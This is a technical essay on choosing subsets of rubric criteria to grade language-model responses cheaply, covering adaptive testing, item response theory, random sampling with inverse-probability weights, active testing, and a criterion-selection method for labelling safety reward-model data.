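The time savings are clearer. Halving the criteria cut the median judging time from 1,457 to 735 seconds per step on the medical prompts and from 1,516 to 771 on the science prompts, about 49% in both cases. Total step time fell by less, 24% and 29%, because each step also includes generating responses and updating the policy's weights. In the science runs, the slowest tenth of steps took more than 7,844 seconds with adaptive selection at half budget, compared with 3,169 under full judging. Part of the cause may be that adaptive selection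 has to wait for one criterion's verdicts before choosing the next, while a static selector can send all its requests at once. However, the medical runs showed no such problem.

Using half the budget did fairly little harm to training, even though Yazdani and colleagues needed a much larger budget to reach 95% correlation. This is probably because training averages over thousands of prompts, so errors that favour different kinds of response on different prompts tend to cancel out. Errors would not cancel out in this way if the selector regularly skipped the same kind of requirement.

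### A fixed bank for comparing systems

Information can also be used to build a short list of criteria once and then apply it to every system. *CalibratedRubric*, a method by Chen, Sun and colleagues, does this by assembling a compact, reusable bank from a large pool of criteria written for many queries. The criteria in the bank do not depend on the response being graded. In most of the experiments, the examinee is a whole AI system, which answers all the queries, and the latent trait is that system's general ability.

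The first stage removes criteria that judges can't apply consistently. Earlier work kept a criterion only if every judge agreed on every output. That rule discards more criteria as systems are added, because each new output is another chance for disagreement. With three judges and ten systems, it kept about 25.5% of criteria. Chen and colleagues calculate that if judges kept making errors at the same rate, it would keep 6.5% with 20 systems and 0.4% with 40.

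Their replacement estimates how often the judges agree on each criterion. Starting from a uniform prior, the estimate is

(number of outputs with full agreement + 1) / (number of outputs + 2)

and the strictest version keeps criteria that score at least 0.80. With 15 systems, a criterion on which the judges agree 13 times scores 0.82 and stays, while one with 12 agreements scores 0.76 and goes. On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, this filter raised the judges' agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743.

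The filter can't detect mistakes that the judges share. On JudgmentBench, the language models marked criteria as met 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% in the human labels. A criterion's measurability score had a correlation of only 0.127 with how well its verdicts agreed with the human ones. The filter needs at least three judges, since two give no independent check on each other.

The second stage picks criteria from those that remain. Ranking them by average information would tend to select many of similar difficulty, all useful for the same middling systems. *CalibratedRubric* instead adds one criterion at a time, choosing whichever most increases

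U = Σ π log(1 + I)

where the sum runs over a range of ability levels, I is the total information that the selected criteria provide at each level, and π is how common that level is. The logarithm gives diminishing returns. A criterion that provides 0.25 units of information adds log 1.25, or 0.22, at a level where the bank has none. If the bank already has 4 units there, it adds only log(5.25/5), or 0.05. The procedure therefore moves on to levels that it has covered poorly. If local independence holds, its value of U is at least 63% of the best that any bank of that size could reach.

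Chen and colleagues tested the selection on 15 systems that write financial research reports. They split the criteria at random into two halves, selected from one half and used the other to produce a reference ranking of the systems. For tasks that support a decision, reaching a rank correlation of 0.95 with the reference took 49 selected criteria, compared with 131 chosen at random. For tasks that involve reasoning from evidence, it took 28 selected criteria, compared with 51 chosen at random.

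Difficulty again seems to matter more than discrimination. Standard model comparisons favoured giving every criterion the same discrimination in five of the six groups of data, and gave mixed results in the sixth. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their two-parameter model as a practical way to target difficulty and cover the ability range. The diminishing-returns rule added little to plain ranking by information. Averaged over 12 bank sizes, it raised the rank correlation by 0.006 and 0.008 on the two financial sets, and the differences on the other sets were not statistically significant.

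Results were much weaker on JudgmentBench, the closest of the six to grading individual responses. Its examinees are 1,314 outputs, and its 30 tasks have about 15 criteria each. The average rank correlation was 0.315 with selected criteria and 0.205 with random ones, compared with about 0.91 and 0.83 for the financial decision tasks. The ability estimates separated only 9.81% of pairs of outputs with confidence. The rubrics were part of the problem. JudgmentBench sorts its outputs into three tiers of quality, whose mean scores were 0.574, 0.583 and 0.612, and selecting the most informative criteria can't help much when a rubric barely separates good work from mediocre work.

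### What the shorter scores are compared with

A good deal of the 95% correlation with full judging is automatic, because the selected criteria are part of the full rubric. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the skipped criteria were redundant. If ten criteria were unrelated and had equal influence, the total of any nine would still correlate with the total of all ten at √0.9, or about 0.95. In Yazdani and colleagues' experiment, random selection reached 95% by judging 90% of the criteria, which matches this formula. The comparison is rough, since RRT's reward is not a simple total, but it suggests that reaching the 95% target depends mostly on keeping most of the rubric, whether or not its criteria measure anything in common.

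In a tougher test, they also split each rubric at random into two halves, ranked the same responses with each half and compared the rankings. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.25 and 0.28 on every dataset with RRT's reward, and between 0.12 and 0.27 with points totals. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.27 means that the two halves put about 64% of pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. The ranking of eight responses from the same model therefore depends heavily on which criteria are in the rubric. When a selector matches the full ranking, part of what it preserves is specific to that list of criteria.

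Chen and colleagues avoid this overlap by basing the reference ranking on criteria that were not available for selection, so a rank correlation of 0.95 is stronger evidence under their design. However, the same 15 systems supplied the data for both halves. The test shows that a small bank can stand in for other criteria when ranking those systems, but not how well it would rank a new one. The systems were also easy to tell apart, with scores from 0.005 to 0.953.

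Both projects made real savings in reproducing rubric scores, but neither checked whether people would agree with the selected criteria as often as with the full set, so the effect on agreement with people is unknown. Yazdani and colleagues evaluated their trained models only on rubric scores, including on outside benchmarks, and collected no human ratings of the responses. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 with a human ranking of systems on the financial reports, but that was for their scoring rules before selection by information.

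### Large pools and short rubrics

Adaptive testing has produced far larger savings when the items are benchmark questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presented ATLAS, which chooses questions separately for each language model. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense inference, ATLAS used an average of 41 questions from a bank of 5,600. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for estimates from 100 random questions.

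Those results depend on resources that rubrics rarely have. Li and colleagues calibrated their questions on more than 3,000 models, and ATLAS gave every model at least 30 questions, as many as a whole medical rubric contains in the RRT experiments. Even with these resources, ATLAS was less precise than its standard errors implied. It stopped when the standard error fell to 0.1, which would normally imply an average error of about 0.08, but Li and colleagues observed about twice that.

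Selections can also differ more when the pool is large. Two models taking ATLAS had 11% to 23% of their questions in common, depending on the benchmark. With a rubric of 30 criteria, two selectors that each drop six must share at least 18 of the 24 they keep, which limits how much better one selector can be than the other.

Even with a large pool of items, adaptive selection can be only a modest improvement on a well-chosen fixed set. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of ranking language models on text-generation tasks such as translation and summarisation, all at the same cost. Rankings from adaptive selection had an average Kendall's tau of 0.75 with the ranking from the full benchmark, compared with 0.71 for a fixed set of the most discriminating items and 0.62 for random items. The adaptive method and the fixed set each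 did best in four of the nine combinations of dataset and metric.

Adapting helped more when the models were unfamiliar. Balkır and colleagues calibrated the items on models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, then ranked three models from other developers. Adaptive selection averaged a tau of 0.76, while the fixed set dropped to 0.63. On TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark, the fixed set ranked the new models in roughly reverse order. With only three models, a single swap changes tau a great deal, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, because a fixed set relies entirely on the original calibration, while adaptive selection can partly correct for its errors. For rubrics, this would favour adapting the choice of criteria when a policy's responses differ greatly from those used to fit the criterion parameters.

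The method of scoring can matter more than the method of selection. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which describes another adaptive system for benchmarks, reports that with ten items, the full method reduced the average error in a model's rank by 9.9 places compared with plain accuracy on random items. Estimating ability with item response theory, still on random items, accounted for 5.9 of those places, and adaptive selection accounted for the other 4.0. With 500 items, selection made almost no difference. In RRT's training results at half budget, the change of reward also produced a larger gain than the choice of criteria.

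The savings also have to make up for the work of calibration. Balkır and colleagues estimate that theirs do so after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset. A benchmark may be used that many times, but a rubric written for one prompt usually won't be.

For long rubrics, the evidence favours starting with a fixed list of criteria ranked by predicted information, then using fully judged responses to check whether adapting the list to each response adds anything. The savings are much smaller for short rubrics. Skipping 21% of seven or eight criteria saves one or two verdicts per response, and a skipped criterion could be as important as the dose in the bicarbonate rubric.

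## When a score from selected criteria is unbiased

An estimate is unbiased if on average it equals its target, so a score from selected criteria can be unbiased for one target and biased for another. The target could be the full-rubric score, latent quality, or what a human expert would decide.

The full-rubric score is fixed once a judge has checked every criterion. Latent quality is a quantity in a model of the verdicts, and two responses of equal quality can get different full-rubric scores by luck. The two agree on average. Yazdani and colleagues prove that, for a fixed rubric, the expected points total rises with quality as long as every criterion's pass rate does. But they can still rank responses differently. When Li and colleagues converted their ability estimates for language models back into accuracies, the results closely matched the raw accuracies, yet ranking the models by ability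 instead of accuracy moved 23% to 31% of them by more than ten places. Ten places is a small move in a list of over 3,000 models, but a method that recovered ability perfectly would still look slightly wrong when checked against accuracy.

No choice of criteria can correct a judge's bias. The language models that graded JudgmentBench were more lenient than the human labellers, and an unbiased estimate of the score they would give using the full rubric would be just as lenient.

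### Four verdicts out of ten

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria that follow the Rasch model, and a response has quality 0.

| Difficulty | Number of criteria | Chance of meeting each | Information from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The expected full-rubric score is 0.68. The four most informative criteria are the four hardest, and the response meets 38% of them on average. Grading a thousand such responses would not remove this difference, because each is graded on the same hard criteria.

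Adapting the criteria to each response can reverse a ranking. For a response of quality −2, the most informative criteria are the easy ones, and it meets half of them. Its raw average of 0.50 is higher than the better response's 0.38, although its expected score on the full rubric is 0.33.

To fix this, we can estimate quality from the four verdicts and then use the model to predict the score on all ten criteria. With the same prior as in the earlier worked example (normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2), a response that meets two of the four hard criteria has an estimated quality of 0.39. At that quality, its chances of meeting the three kinds of criteria are 0.92, 0.60 and 0.35, so its predicted score is 0.74. A response that meets only one has an estimated quality of −0.50 and a predicted score of 0.60. The table averages over every possible outcome, with the same four criteria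 each time.

| True quality | Expected full-rubric score | Raw average of the four | Predicted score on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Prediction removes most of the error. Most of the remaining error comes from the prior, which pulls estimates towards 0. The pull is strongest for the poor response, which usually misses all four criteria. Those misses show that its quality is low but not how low. An adaptive procedure would have moved on to the easy criteria by that point.

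Truong, Tu and colleagues, in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, tested this kind of prediction by estimating a language model's ability from 50 random benchmark questions and predicting its answers to 50 others. The predictions ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 78% of the time. Using the model's average score on the first 50 gave 50%, but that comparison is uninformative because the average assigns the same probability to every question. In Yazdani and colleagues' experiment with hidden verdicts, which is a fairer test, averaging a response's other verdicts ranked a met criterion above an unmet one 69.3% of the time, compared with 79.5% for their full method.

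### Why the selection rule can drop out

The repair estimates quality from criteria that a program picked because of earlier verdicts. It may seem that the estimate ought to allow for this. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out general conditions for ignoring the process that leaves data missing, and Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, applied them to tests, including adaptive ones. In rubric grading the missing data are the verdicts that nobody requested. The argument needs three premises:

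1. The choice of criteria depends only on recorded verdicts and on things settled before grading, such as the prompt and the criteria's difficulties. Given that record, the chance of skipping a criterion does not depend on the verdict it would have received. Rubin's term for this is "missing at random".
2. The settings of the selection rule, such as its budget, carry no information about the response's quality.
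3. The response model is correct, including local independence.

Let s be the chance that the rule picks a particular criterion at a given step, given the verdicts so far. The probability of the whole record is the product, over all steps, of

s × P if the response met the criterion, or s × (1 − P) if it did not.

Under the first two premises, none of the s terms contains q, so together they multiply the likelihood by a constant. This constant doesn't change the quality at which the likelihood peaks or a Bayesian posterior. Under the third premise, the remaining terms are correct.

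Suppose a rule starts with a criterion of difficulty 0, then picks one of difficulty 1 after a pass or −2 after a failure. If a response passes the first criterion and fails the second, the probability of this record is P₀ × 1 × (1 − P₁), where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of passing the criteria of difficulty 0 and 1. The middle factor is 1 because the rule always picks the harder criterion after a pass. An evaluator who had fixed those two criteria in advance would get the same expression and the same estimate.

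This result covers likelihood and Bayesian estimates, but not averages. Rubin's conditions are stricter for conclusions that depend on how a statistic would vary from sample to sample. *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models* (van Rijn, Ali and colleagues, 2023) reports that Mislevy and Wu proved that adaptive tests satisfy the weaker condition but not the stricter one. For example, if half of all responses have quality −2 and half have quality 2, then 39% of them meet the criterion of difficulty 1. Under the two-step rule, a judge checks that criterion only on responses that passed the first one, and 65% of those meet it. Recalibrating the criterion from that pass rate would make it look far too easy.

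Tests of local independence have the same problem. In the two-step example, every response with a verdict on the harder criterion has passed the first one, so those records cannot show how the two verdicts vary together. *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?* (Mislevy and Chang, 1998) showed that the apparent conflict with the assumption disappears once the probabilities include the selection mechanism. But van Rijn and colleagues found that a standard residual check gives wrong results on adaptive data unless the analyst adjusts it for the design, and the adjustments quickly get complicated. For rubrics, it is easier to test local independence on a sample of responses judged on every criterion.

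### When the argument fails

A selector that reads the response can break the first premise. Suppose a language model skims a response and picks criteria the response seems likely to fail. It picks a criterion 90% of the time if the response would miss it and 30% of the time if the response would meet it. If the response has quality 0 and the criteria have difficulty 0, the response would meet half the criteria in the pool, but only a quarter of the collected verdicts are "met". With many such criteria, the estimated quality approaches −1.10 instead of 0, so collecting more verdicts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. A selector that reads both responses in a pair and looks for differences can cause a similar problem.

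Some information about the response is less harmful. If a selector gives harder criteria to longer responses because they tend to be better, and length is related to the verdicts only through quality, the likelihood is still correct. A Bayesian evaluator should then record the length and use separate priors for long and short responses. The selector does more harm when it uses clues about particular verdicts, such as a missing dose. Yazdani and colleagues' method and FLASK avoid this problem because neither selector reads the response.

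The third premise is harder to guarantee. Suppose the six easy criteria in the example actually measure clarity, and a response of quality 0 on the other four has a clarity of only −2. Its expected full-rubric score is then 0.45, but the predicted score would still average 0.66, and no one could detect the error from the four verdicts. Judging every criterion avoids this error, because the observed points total is correct whether or not any response model fits.

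Even with a correct likelihood, an adaptive estimate needs reasonable criteria to converge on the true quality. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, proved that under the Rasch model, the estimate converges if the test always chooses the most informative item. The standard error approaches 2/√n after n well-matched items, which would be about 0.76 for seven verdicts. When discriminations vary, the proof requires them to stay between fixed limits. In one counterexample, discrimination grows as the cube of the item's position. High discrimination makes each update small, so after an unlucky start the estimate can stay more than one unit too low forever. In another, the discriminations shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the total information never reaches 0.42, however long the test. A rubric is unlikely to contain such sequences,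 but badly overestimating a discrimination could cause a milder version of the first problem.

### Bias from having few verdicts

Maximum likelihood estimates, which use no prior, are also biased in short tests. Frederic Lord showed in 1983 that they lie too far from the centre: good responses look a little too good and poor ones too poor. Linacre (2009), in *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, gives the size of the bias under the Rasch model as

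−J / (2I²), where J = Σ P(1 − P)(1 − 2P) and I = Σ P(1 − P)

If every criterion's difficulty equals the response's quality, each P is one half, so J and the bias are both zero. The bias grows when most criteria are too easy or too hard. Thomas Warm's 1989 correction subtracts this bias from the estimate.

For a response that meets three of the four hard criteria, the correction lowers the estimate from 1.66 to 1.34. But Linacre found that the correction worked only for tests of at least seven items, and in tests that long the bias may hardly matter. For 25 evenly spaced items, Linacre averaged over all 33.5 million possible answer patterns and found a bias below 0.1 for anyone within two units of the test's centre, compared with a standard error of about 0.5.

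Uniform verdicts are a bigger problem with short rubrics. A response of quality 0 misses all four hard criteria 13% of the time, which makes the quality estimate minus infinity and the predicted score zero. The predicted full-rubric score averages 0.61 across all outcomes, compared with 0.66 under the prior and a target of 0.68. Correcting the quality estimate would not fully correct the predicted score, because it is a curved function of quality.

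### Drawing criteria at random

An evaluator who does not trust any response model can choose criteria at random, with known probabilities, and weight each verdict by the inverse of its criterion's probability. A criterion with a one-in-four chance of being chosen counts four times when it is chosen, to make up for the three draws in four that leave it out.

Let criterion j carry w points out of a rubric total of W, let Y be its verdict, and let S be 1 if the draw includes it and 0 if not. Its chance of selection is π. The estimated full-rubric score is

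T̂ = (1/W) Σ S w Y / π

The verdicts are fixed and only the draw is random. Since S averages π, the estimate averages

(1/W) Σ π w Y / π = (1/W) Σ w Y

which is the full-rubric score. The proof doesn't use latent quality, difficulty or local independence. It also concerns this particular response's actual score, whereas the model-based repair aims at the average for responses of the same quality.

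Dividing by π requires every criterion to have some chance of selection. Suppose an evaluator never checks the dose in the bicarbonate rubric. The response that recommended 390 mEq scores 0.55 on the full rubric, and a response with the same verdicts except for a correct dose would score 0.77. Both give the evaluator the same data, so no weighting can separate them. The usual rule, always choosing the most informative criterion, has this flaw because it gives each criterion a probability of either one or zero at every step. Giving every criterion a small minimum chance of selection avoids it.

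### The cost in variance

Small probabilities mean large weights, which make the estimate noisy. If the draws are independent and the evaluator weights the criteria that the response meets, the variance is

Σ (w/W)² Y (1 − π) / π

Suppose a response to the ten-criterion rubric meets the six easy criteria and one of difficulty 0, so its score is 0.70. An evaluator can collect only four verdicts on average. It can give every criterion a 40% chance of being checked, or favour the informative criteria by giving each of the four hard ones a 77.5% chance and each easy one 15%. It can also weight the criteria met, the criteria missed (subtracting the result from 1), or the gap between each verdict and a prediction made beforehand. All of these give unbiased estimates, but their standard errors differ greatly.

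| What the evaluator weights | Equal chances | Informative criteria favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Criteria missed | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gap from the verdict predicted at quality 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Favouring informative criteria nearly doubles the error when the evaluator counts passes. Most passes come from easy criteria, each of which is rarely drawn but counts almost seven times when it is. Counting failures works much better here because all the failures are among the criteria the judge checks often.

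That advantage disappears if the response fails an easy criterion. The standard error in the "missed" row then rises from 0.09 to 0.26, and if the draw includes that criterion, that one verdict lowers the score by 0.67. Serious failures that the selector considered unlikely are therefore the hardest to estimate this way.

Even the smaller errors in the table are large for a single response. Averaging over a thousand responses like this one, with independent draws and equal chances, reduces the error from 0.32 to 0.01. Random selection therefore suits a benchmark total much better than a decision about one answer.

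### Surveys and constitutions

Large educational surveys make the same trade-off. In matrix sampling, each student answers only part of the question pool, so the survey can cover a whole subject in limited testing time, and results are reported for groups of students instead of individuals. Many surveys use balanced incomplete block designs, in which every pair of question blocks appears together equally often. With seven criteria and three verdicts per response, seven sets of three can cover all 21 pairs exactly once. Assigning these sets to responses at random gives each criterion a 3/7 chance of selection. It also makes it possible to measure how any two criteria vary together, which the two-step adaptive rule could not do.

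Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, drew its criteria at random too. To produce preference labels, a language model compared two responses under one principle, drawn for each comparison from a list of 16. A model trained on many such labels learns roughly the average preference across the principles, with equal weight on each. The draw is unbiased for that average, but not for a target in which some principles matter more. Averaging also differs from voting. If ten principles each favour response A with probability 0.6 and the other six each favour B with probability 0.9, A wins the vote by ten to six, but its average preference is only 0.41. (Random selection during training may also affect which criteria a policy learns to exploit, which is a separate matter from bias.)

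### Active testing

Active testing tries to keep the guarantee of a random draw while concentrating on informative cases. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, developed it for choosing which test examples to label. They point out that labelling the examples a model is least sure about, then averaging, will probably overstate its error rate, because those examples tend to be harder than the rest. Their remedy combines a random draw with an estimator called LURE. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N, the weight is

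v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

Here q is the probability of drawing that example at that step, not latent quality. If every remaining example is equally likely to be drawn, the weight v is 1. If four examples are to be labeled from a pool of ten, and the first one drawn had a 5% chance of being picked instead of the 10% it would have had under equal chances, its weight is 1.67. The probabilities may depend on all the labels so far, so an adaptive procedure can be unbiased even if its response model is wrong, provided that it draws at random and records the probabilities.

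Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a second model to predict where the evaluated model would do badly. Across four text-classification datasets, this lowered estimation error by a median of 32% compared with giving every example an equal chance of being labeled. They preferred LURE to averaging the second model's predictions because, with LURE, a crude second model affects only which examples get labels and how much they count.

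LURE can still perform poorly when the predictions are crude. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted it to models that write out their answers, and it did not beat giving every question an equal chance of selection on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights. Whenever the predicting model was confident about questions that the stronger model was uncertain about, those questions had a low chance of selection and therefore a very large weight if drawn.

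Their alternative sorts questions into groups by how much the predicting model's answers vary in meaning, then draws questions at random within each group, with equal chances. Groups with less predictable outcomes get more labels, but with the settings they used, a question in the most favoured group is at most about 1.7 times as likely to be drawn as one in the least favoured. At 70 labels, the method reduced mean squared error by up to 28%, and on average it needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision.

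Grouping would also suit rubrics, because criteria can be grouped by predicted difficulty. For the response that scores 0.70, drawing four of the ten criteria with equal chances gives a standard error of 0.19. Drawing one easy criterion and three hard ones reduces it to 0.06. However, the single easy verdict then counts for six criteria, so a response that fails one easy criterion would still get a noisy score.

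The advantage over plain random sampling also depends on how well the predictions carry over to new models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on efficient evaluation, notes that random sampling can remain competitive when new models differ greatly from those used to design the selection. It also recommends logging each model's full path through an adaptive test so that others can reproduce it. A rubric system needs the same log, with selection probabilities, for any of these corrections to work.

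### Human labels and unknown probabilities

When people choose which responses to label, nobody knows the selection probabilities, and even weak selection can bias the average. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a simulation on PRISM, a dataset of people's satisfaction ratings for chatbot conversations. The simulation slightly favoured responses that users had rejected. With 5% of responses labelled, the correlation between being labelled and the rating was 0.029 in size. The bias equals this correlation times √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations, where f is the share labelled, so the average shifted by about 0.13 standard deviations. The bias persisted as the number of labels grew, while the 95% confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value and contained the true average much less often than they should.

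Estimating the selection probabilities afterwards may remove only part of the bias. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) compares the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning on problems it answered correctly with its faithfulness on all problems. The rate was about 0.58 on the correctly answered problems and 0.51 on all problems. Weights based on the number of reasoning steps removed 23% of this gap, and a more flexible version removed 34%. No weight exceeded 3.83, so extreme weights do not explain the remaining gap. More likely, selection also depended on factors other than the number of steps, and the weights did not account for them.

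A deliberate random draw avoids this. It also lets an evaluator estimate what human experts would decide without asking them about every criterion. The evaluator has a language model judge all the criteria, then sends a random sample of its verdicts to people. Suppose the model marks 60% of all criteria as met, but in the sample people mark 12 percentage points fewer as met than the model. The corrected rate is 48%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that such an estimate remains unbiased even when the selection probabilities vary and the predictions that people correct improve over time. The evaluator may use earlier human checks to improve a prediction, but must finalize it before drawing the next verdict to check.

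## Choosing criteria by the differences they show

A criterion that two responses meet equally well can't affect their preference label, so several methods favour criteria on which the responses differ. A selector has to use the responses or their verdicts to find these criteria, so the argument for ignoring the selection rule no longer holds. The largest differences may also be partly due to chance.

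### Five criteria out of a hundred

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* to label pairs of responses for safety training. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety criteria and kept the 100 that overlapped least in meaning. The pool covers subjects as different as voting rights, animal welfare, privacy and politeness. A judge model, Llama3-70B, answers "Yes", "No" or "Irrelevant" when asked whether a response follows a criterion. The score is the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No", so it runs from −1 to 1.

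For each pair of responses, A and B, the method selects the five criteria with the highest values of

|score of A − score of B| + 2 × similarity

Similarity compares the criterion's wording with the prompt's, which should help exclude off-topic criteria. The response with the higher average score on the five criteria becomes the preferred one.

Finding the largest gaps directly takes 200 scores per pair. Li and colleagues did this for 63,000 pairs, then trained a small model to predict the five criteria from the prompt and the two responses. With this selector, a new pair needs only ten scores. They labelled 1,000 new pairs this way and used them to fine-tune an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters.

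The worked cases show where the method works best and where it is most doubtful. One prompt asks for a social media handbook for the armed forces. Only response A discusses security and privacy, and four of the five selected criteria concern those subjects. Both responses recommend authenticity, so the gap on that criterion is nearly zero and the method does not select it.

Another prompt asks for ideas for short videos about pets. The selection includes a criterion about privacy, which has a gap of 0.53. Neither list discusses privacy, though one suggests a segment on pet cameras. The selection leaves out animal welfare, the criterion most similar to the prompt, because its gap is only 0.04. Similarities for this prompt range from 0.11 to 0.26, so the similarity term can favour one criterion over another by at most 0.30, which is too little to outweigh the difference between the two gaps.

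In a third case, the user wants the model to talk like Chandler, the sarcastic character in the television series *Friends*. Response A is cheerful and response B is sarcastic. Three of the five selected criteria penalise rudeness, judgmental language and a lack of politeness, and those three account for 77% of the total gap. The cheerful response wins, although the user arguably wanted sarcasm.

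### What the theorem proves

Li and colleagues support their method with a theorem. Each criterion "votes" for the response that scores higher on it. The theorem states that choosing the criteria with the largest gaps maximises the mutual information between their votes and the true preference, meaning that these votes reduce uncertainty about the preference as much as any five can. (It leaves out the similarity term.) The proof rests on two premises:

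- **Independent votes.** Once the true preference is fixed, one criterion's vote does not help to predict another's.
- **Reliable gaps.** A vote with a gap of size d is right with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), so a larger gap means a more reliable vote.

If the two responses are equally likely to be the better one beforehand, a single vote carries this many bits of information:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

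A vote with a gap of 0.02 is right 50.5% of the time and carries 0.00007 bits of information. With a gap of 0.30, it is right 57% of the time and carries 0.016 bits. With a gap of 0.97, it is right 73% of the time and carries 0.15 bits.

The published proof adds up the information from separate votes, which isn't valid in general. For example, seven votes with gaps of 0.97 would provide 1.06 bits of information about a question whose answer contains only one bit. The conclusion still holds, because a less reliable vote is equivalent to a more reliable one with some answers flipped at random, so replacing it with the more reliable vote can never lose information.

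The independence premise is doubtful for criteria such as the three about politeness in the *Friends* example. If they all depend on the same sarcastic tone, they are closer to one vote than to three. Removing similarly worded criteria from the pool reduces this problem, but differently worded criteria can still depend on the same feature of a response.

A deeper problem is that the theorem compares sets of five votes only with each other, not with all 100 votes. For example, suppose 95 criteria favour A by 0.02 each and five favour B by 0.30 each. The average over all 100 criteria favours A by 0.004, but the average over the five largest gaps favours B by 0.30.

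The theorem's premises determine which label is better. If a vote is right with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), its log-odds of being right are d. The log-odds of independent votes add up, so the best label comes from adding all the gaps, with a plus sign for A and a minus sign for B. The total is 95 × 0.02 − 5 × 0.30 = 0.4 in favour of A, which gives A a 60% chance of being better. The five largest gaps alone would give B an 82% chance.

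If the premises hold, the five criteria with the largest gaps are the best choice for an evaluator who can use only five, but using all 100 is better still. If five criteria in fact produce better labels than all 100, at least one premise must be wrong.

### Real differences and accidental ones

The premise to test is that the gaps are reliable, because a large gap can have several causes. The responses may really differ, the judge may have misread one of them, or the criterion may not apply and the score may be close to arbitrary. Li and colleagues found that the judge's scores on irrelevant criteria fluctuated when it could answer only "Yes" or "No", so they added "Irrelevant" as a third answer.

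Suppose the responses are equally good and all 100 gaps are independent noise with the same standard deviation. The five largest will still average about 2.3 standard deviations in size. Their directions are random, so the label is equally likely to favor A or B. But the average difference between A and B over those five criteria will typically be about one standard deviation, ten times what it would be over all 100, so the pair will look like a clear case even though there is no real difference.

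Now suppose every criterion has a small real gap in favour of A, a tenth as large as the noise. Averaging all 100 criteria then favours A 84% of the time, compared with about 70% for the five criteria with the largest observed gaps and 59% for five chosen at random. Selecting by size works better than selecting at random, but it discards useful evidence from the other 95 criteria.

Defenders of the method can reply that the small gaps may be noise. In a pool that covers topics from voting rights to animal welfare, most criteria are irrelevant to a given prompt. If five of 100 criteria are relevant, each with a real gap three times the size of the noise, and the other 95 show only noise, then the five largest gaps will nearly always give the right label, while averaging all 100 will give it only about 93% of the time.

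This reply doesn't quite fit the example with 95 gaps of 0.02, because independent errors would not all have the same sign. If each gap had a random error of 0.05, the average of 95 errors would usually be within 0.01 of zero, and 0.02 would be nearly four standard errors away. But the errors may not be independent. A judge that slightly prefers longer answers could favour A by a small amount on every criterion, and an average over all the criteria would count that preference 95 times. Telling this bias from a small but real advantage requires a second judge with different habits, or human labels, because the gaps would look the same in both cases.

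Psychometricians call the general problem *capitalization on chance*. Picking the highest of many noisy estimates tends to favor those whose errors happen to raise them, so the selected items look better than they are. In *Capitalization on Item Calibration Error in Adaptive Testing* (2000), Wim van der Linden and Cees Glas used simulations to show that this has a dramatic effect on ability estimates in adaptive tests. They noted that its severity depends partly on the length of the test relative to the size of the item pool.

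A calculation shows why that ratio matters. Suppose every criterion has a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates have a standard error of 0.3. Picking the top 5% by estimated discrimination overstates their information by a factor of 2.6, so the reported standard error of the quality estimate is 38% too small. Keeping the top 80% overstates the information by 27% and makes the standard error 11% too small. A method that picks five criteria from 100 is therefore much more prone to overstating its precision than one that skips a fifth of a rubric.

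The trained selector partly protects Li and colleagues' method from random errors in the judge's scores. It chooses the criteria for a new pair before the judge scores that pair, so an error in those scores can't influence the choice. The selector also learned from 63,000 pairs, and errors with no pattern are hard to learn. But it would learn any consistent bias in the judge's scores, because the same judge produced the gaps it trained on.

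### What the labels taught the reward model

To test the selection method, Li and colleagues trained reward models on labels produced in different ways and evaluated them on the safety part of RewardBench. Each of its 740 items has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and the model is correct if it scores the preferred response higher. In 490 items, the preferred response is a refusal. The other 250 have harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and the preferred response answers the question. The "should refuse" column below combines the benchmark's four refusal subsets, weighted by size.

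| Source of training labels | Should refuse | Should respond | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original reward model) | 90.8 | 96.4 | 92.7 |
| Five fixed criteria | 91.3 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| Five random criteria per pair | 92.2 | 95.4 | 93.3 |
| Five criteria picked by GPT-4 | 91.0 | 96.4 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4's overall preference | 92.0 | 96.0 | 93.4 |
| All 100 criteria | 93.1 | 95.6 | 93.9 |
| Five criteria from the trained selector | 96.1 | 93.2 | 95.1 |

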